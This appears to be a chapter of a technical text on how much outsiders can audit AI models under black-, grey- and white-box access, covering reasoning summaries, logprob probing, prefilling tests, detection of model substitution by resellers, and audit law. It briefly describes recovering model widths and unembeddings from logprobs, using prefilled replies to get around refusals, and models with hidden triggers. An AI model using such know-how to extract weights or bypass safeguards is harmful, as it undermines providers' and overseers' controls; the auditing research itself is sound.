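A provider that has logged its tokens can replay an incident and record any activation it wants. Customers, researchers and regulators usually have only what the provider's interface returns. People commonly distinguish black-box access (output text only), grey-box access (some output scores as well) and white-box access (weights and activations). A finer division shows more clearly which methods an outsider can use:

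| What the outsider gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Final text | Behavioural tests, comparing two models' replies, checking which model is answering |
| Reasoning, in summary or in full | Monitoring the chain of thought, or whatever the summary kept of it |
| Scores for the top tokens | Measuring small shifts between answers, fitting probes to the scores, testing for memorised text |
| The ability to begin the model's answer | Getting the next token at any point in a chosen passage |
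| Activations | Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, plus steering and patching if the outsider can also edit them |
| Weights | Lenses, gradients, fine-tuning and all the methods above |
| Training data and checkpoints | Text matching, influence estimates, finding when a feature appeared |

Open-weight models such as Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss give access to everything except the last row, and Pythia and OLMo give access to that too. The public has much less access to Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 Astra, and cannot see their activations.

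### Reasoning, mostly in summary

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models return an empty field by default. Each reply also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software can send back for Claude to continue from. If a user asks Fable 5.2 to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer, the system may refuse. The Korean edition of an earlier Anthropic guide, *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, offered the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" through the sales team.

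According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, developers can similarly request a summary of a model's reasoning but not the raw text, and some may first have to verify their organisation. Gemini returns only the final output unless a developer turns on thought summaries, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています*. For the open-weight gpt-oss models, however, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks hosting services to return the raw reasoning by default.

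If a step is missing from a summary, an outsider can't tell whether the model never wrote it or the summariser left it out. Findings about how well people can monitor raw reasoning therefore don't carry over to the summaries customers read. Outsiders can measure the length of the hidden reasoning, because OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens it bills for. They could use these counts to check whether a new model writes less reasoning than its predecessor, but they couldn't tell which kinds of steps it no longer writes.

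### What the scores contain

If $h$ is the normalised final vector, the full list of logits is

$$z = Uh,$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, $z$ has 100,000 entries, but they span at most 4,096 dimensions. In the toy model from the discussion of logit attribution, the final vector before normalisation was (2,1). Paris and Rome, with unembedding vectors (1,1) and (1,−1), scored 3 and 1. Half the sum of these scores is 2 and half their difference is 1, which gives back the vector. A third token with the unembedding vector (2,0) would have to score 4, so its score would add no information.

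The complete list of scores therefore normally contains everything in the final vector at that position. An outsider doesn't need to know $U$ to use it. If $U^+$ is a matrix for which $U^+U = I$, then

$$w\cdot h = (w^\top U^+)\,z,$$

so any linear probe on the vector has an equivalent on the scores, and one can find it by fitting a probe to the scores directly. Interfaces that return scores usually give log probabilities, which are the logits minus one number shared by all tokens. This makes little difference.

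Scores also reveal information about the weights. Anyone who collects more than 4,096 complete lists of scores and counts their independent directions learns the model's width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea to find the widths of two of OpenAI's older models, 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered their unembedding matrices up to a change of coordinates. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to restrict scores.

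The top 20 scores contain much less information than a complete list. They give 20 measurements of a 4,096-dimensional vector and show that every other token scored lower. Even a complete list leaves out anything that earlier layers computed but the final vector no longer contains.

#### How much survives to the output

At Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared what outsiders and insiders could learn from the same forward pass. They used three open vision-language models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters and 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten objects. They showed a model a picture and asked a question such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the picture from several sources:

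- the residual stream, using whichever layer worked best
- the scores for "yes" and "no" that a tuned lens gave at every layer
- the final scores of a fixed set of high-scoring tokens
- a simulated interface that shows only the 20 highest scores for each question, with every hidden score set to the lowest visible one

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

| What the probe used | Colour of the object in question | Its size | Its material | Average error in counting the other objects |
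|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream | 85% | 89% | 84% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 81% | 69% | 1.13 |
| Final scores for two tokens | 14% | 56% | 50% | 1.78 |
| As many final scores as the tuned lens gave | 85% | 81% | 71% | 1.27 |
| Only the top 20 scores visible | 48% | 67% | 61% | 1.55 |

When the number of scores was the same (between 66 and 82, depending on the model), the final output revealed more about the object's colour than the tuned lens did, and slightly less about the rest of the scene. An outsider who could see that many output scores would therefore have learned about as much as someone using the tuned lens on the model's internals.

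Colour is partly easy to recover because many of the questions name it, so a probe can succeed by recovering the question's wording. The table omits shape because every question names it. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also checked properties that the question hadn't mentioned, and the probes recovered those too, though less accurately.

The limit of 20 scores removes much of this information. Accuracy on colour fell to 48 per cent for Qwen, 56 per cent for LLaVA and 36 per cent for Llama. The researchers also tested ordinary photographs, with questions about something other than people. A probe on Qwen's residual stream identified with 94 per cent accuracy whether a photograph contained a person. With 20 visible scores, accuracy was at most 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that such an interface still leaks many attributes. That is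 fair for the object being asked about, but the interface leaks little about the background.

An attacker would also need labelled examples. In the two tasks tested with different numbers of training queries, 100 were enough to beat chance, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000. The probes show what information the scores contain but not whether the model used it to answer.

#### Which providers still return scores

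Fedzechkina and colleagues chose 20 because Gemini and several OpenAI models return that many log probabilities, but some newer models return none. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log probabilities or custom values for temperature or top-p, two settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens. The restriction on log probabilities is older than Astra. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote an error message that rules them out for reasoning models, although one developer got some from GPT-5.1.

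Google introduced scores for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A customer reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't. This is one user's experience, not Google's stated policy. Claude's interface has no documented option for scores.

Outsiders can estimate a token's probability by asking the same question many times, but this is practical only for common tokens. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 samples. In recent Claude models, developers also can't change the top-p setting from 0.99, so the software drops roughly the least likely 1 per cent of the distribution and some rare tokens never appear. In one of these models, Fable 5.2, thinking is always on, so an answer can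 follow different hidden reasoning each time. The frequencies then average over many different final vectors and can't be used to reconstruct any one of them.

### Beginning the model's answer

Some interfaces allow prefilling, in which a customer writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. This lets an auditor use an assistant somewhat like a base model, by supplying a passage and recording the next token.

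Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, used this to test whether a model had trained on a set of documents. At up to 16 positions in each document, they asked for the next token twice, once after the preceding text alone and once with extracts from similar documents placed in front. They set $\delta$ to 1 where the extracts corrected a wrong prediction, to −1 where they spoiled a correct one, and to 0 elsewhere. If $\mu$ is the average of the non-zero values, the score is

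$$S = \frac{1-\mu}{2}.$$

Extracts tend to help with unfamiliar text and to interfere with text the model has memorised. In one patent document from the training data of Pythia-410M, a small open model, they helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, for a score of 0.85. In one from 2025, they helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

Across 11 open base models, the chance that a training dataset scored higher than an unseen one averaged 95.2 per cent. A method that needs token scores reached 96.1 per cent, so an auditor without token scores can do this task almost as well. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, and differences in style or subject over time may have made them easier to tell apart.

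The test worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the passage, and the correct token appeared at only about 1 per cent of positions. For the DeepSeek and Kimi models, likely training data scored close to text from 2026. Lau and colleagues accept that black-box evidence alone can't prove that a developer used particular data.

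Auditors are also losing the ability to prefill replies. In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefilling to control a reply's format, but it now rejects prefilling for Claude 4.6 and all later models. Prefilling can help people get around refusals by making a reply begin with agreement, so removing it has a safety benefit but also makes auditing harder.

### Which model is answering

All these tests assume that the outsider knows which model is replying. But many customers reach models through resellers, who can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

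*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model often contradicts itself on very obscure ones. The test uses facts between these extremes, mostly numbers in this study, on which one model repeats the same answer while others often give a different one. The answer can be wrong, since the test only compares answers.

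The auditor first collects such questions from an endpoint known to serve the right model. Asking them again shows how often the model disagrees with its own earlier answers, and the auditor calculates a cautious upper bound $p_0$ for that rate. The reseller's endpoint then gets the same questions. If $k$ of its $n$ answers differ from the stored ones, the auditor calculates

$$P(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_0),$$

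and flags the endpoint if the result is below 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with itself on about 3 of 224 questions, which gives a bound of about 4.4 per cent. With that bound, about 16 mismatches out of 224, or 7 per cent, are enough for a flag. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" had 43.8 per cent.

In tests with 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations where a reseller diverted some requests to a budget model, two rounds of questions achieved a 95 per cent detection rate only when the diverted share reached 15 to 34 per cent, depending on the models.

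Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and found seven inconsistent with their references, six of them sold as Claude models. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would account for only one or two of these. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the method flagged five of the cheaper versions but only one of the more expensive ones.

The researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution, because a flag doesn't identify its cause. They tested several harmless explanations, such as different system prompts and rounded weights, and the method was stable in most of these tests.

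Passing the audit is very weak evidence about a model's internals. Two models could agree on hundreds of obscure numbers and still differ in what they refuse or in whether they have a hidden trigger. The questions are also deliberately harmless, so they wouldn't set off the safeguards that route some of Fable's queries to an Opus model. Anthropic's service could therefore pass the audit every time while the Opus model answers some customers' questions.

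Outsiders can learn more if the advertised model has open weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a local copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and many from the copy, scores every reply by how highly the copy ranks its tokens, and finds the percentile of the service's reply among the local ones. If it scores higher than 45 of 50 local replies, its percentile is 0.9. When the service runs the same model, the percentiles from many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an uneven spread is evidence of a difference.

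The test can detect when Gemma 2's weights have been rounded to four bits, which can damage many of the features an inspector would look for. If the service passes, an inspector can reasonably study the local copy instead, at least for prompts like those in the test. Outsiders can't do this for Claude or GPT-6 Astra because they have no local copy of either model.

Outsiders can also lose access to a closed model they use as a reference. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, and according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), researchers who still need the model have to apply through a special programme.

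### Whether auditors need the internals

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts will miss serious problems. Nobody can try every prompt, and a model may misbehave on only a few. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for those prompts, fine-tune the model to see what it could easily learn to do, and look for knowledge that its replies don't reveal. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, because these suggest where to look.

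Later experiments support the argument. In Shone and Dunlap's audits of models with hidden behaviours, adding steering and neuron readings nearly doubled the auditor's success rate. Their work on unlearning shows that scores alone can change a conclusion, because the scores revealed answers that some models no longer chose.

#### Security and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying and fine-tune away its refusals. Carlini's attack showed that even scores can reveal part of the weights. But an auditor can use the internals without copying them. Casper and colleagues proposed that auditors work through restricted interfaces or on the developer's premises, with legal safeguards against leaks. A probe that returns one number per conversation discloses far less than raw activations.

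Under this arrangement, the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the analysis on the model it sells. A fingerprint test could compare the audited copy's replies with those of the public service. It would detect a crude swap, but not a small fine-tune that leaves factual recall intact.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which already have the tools and computing power. It is a bigger obstacle for auditors, who would have to either adapt their software to each new architecture or borrow the developer's tools and give up some independence.

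#### Evidence that auditors can misread

White-box evidence can also make an audit worse. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For some reports, it also received evidence from inside another small model, Gemma 2 2B, such as labels of active sparse-autoencoder features and logit-lens readings. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports on scales from 1 to 5.

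Reports based on internal evidence were about as correct as those based on the passage's text (4.60 and 4.68), but their claims were less well grounded in the passage (3.25 versus 4.52). Supplying both kinds of evidence restored the grounding and produced the most useful reports, though they still misused evidence more than reports based on the text alone. The combined evidence was also much larger, so its advantage may not come from combining the two kinds.

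Yoo also supplied internal evidence that belonged to a different passage. The reports cited it almost as often as relevant evidence (9.65 items per report versus 10.13). Of these 60 reports, 39 were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

Internal evidence could add little in Yoo's task, because a reader can understand a policy passage without inspecting any model. A stronger auditor might also have noticed the mismatch. Shone and Dunlap's auditor had to answer questions about the model itself, and the internals were useful for that. Yoo's experiment is therefore weak evidence against giving auditors white-box access, but a good reason to require controls. For example, an auditor who cites activations could be required to show that substituting activations from an unrelated case changes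 the conclusion.

### What laws and commitments require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before the standards are due.

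Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But neither this requirement nor a developer's promise to hire an auditor determines whether the auditor can examine activations or only documents and an ordinary interface.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about access. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, itself or through independent experts, and to request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This seems broad enough to cover activations, but the Commission has to request them, and the article doesn't give private auditors the same right. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to giving some external evaluators a model's chain of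 thought, where one is available, which ordinary customers of Claude and GPT-6 Astra can't get in full.
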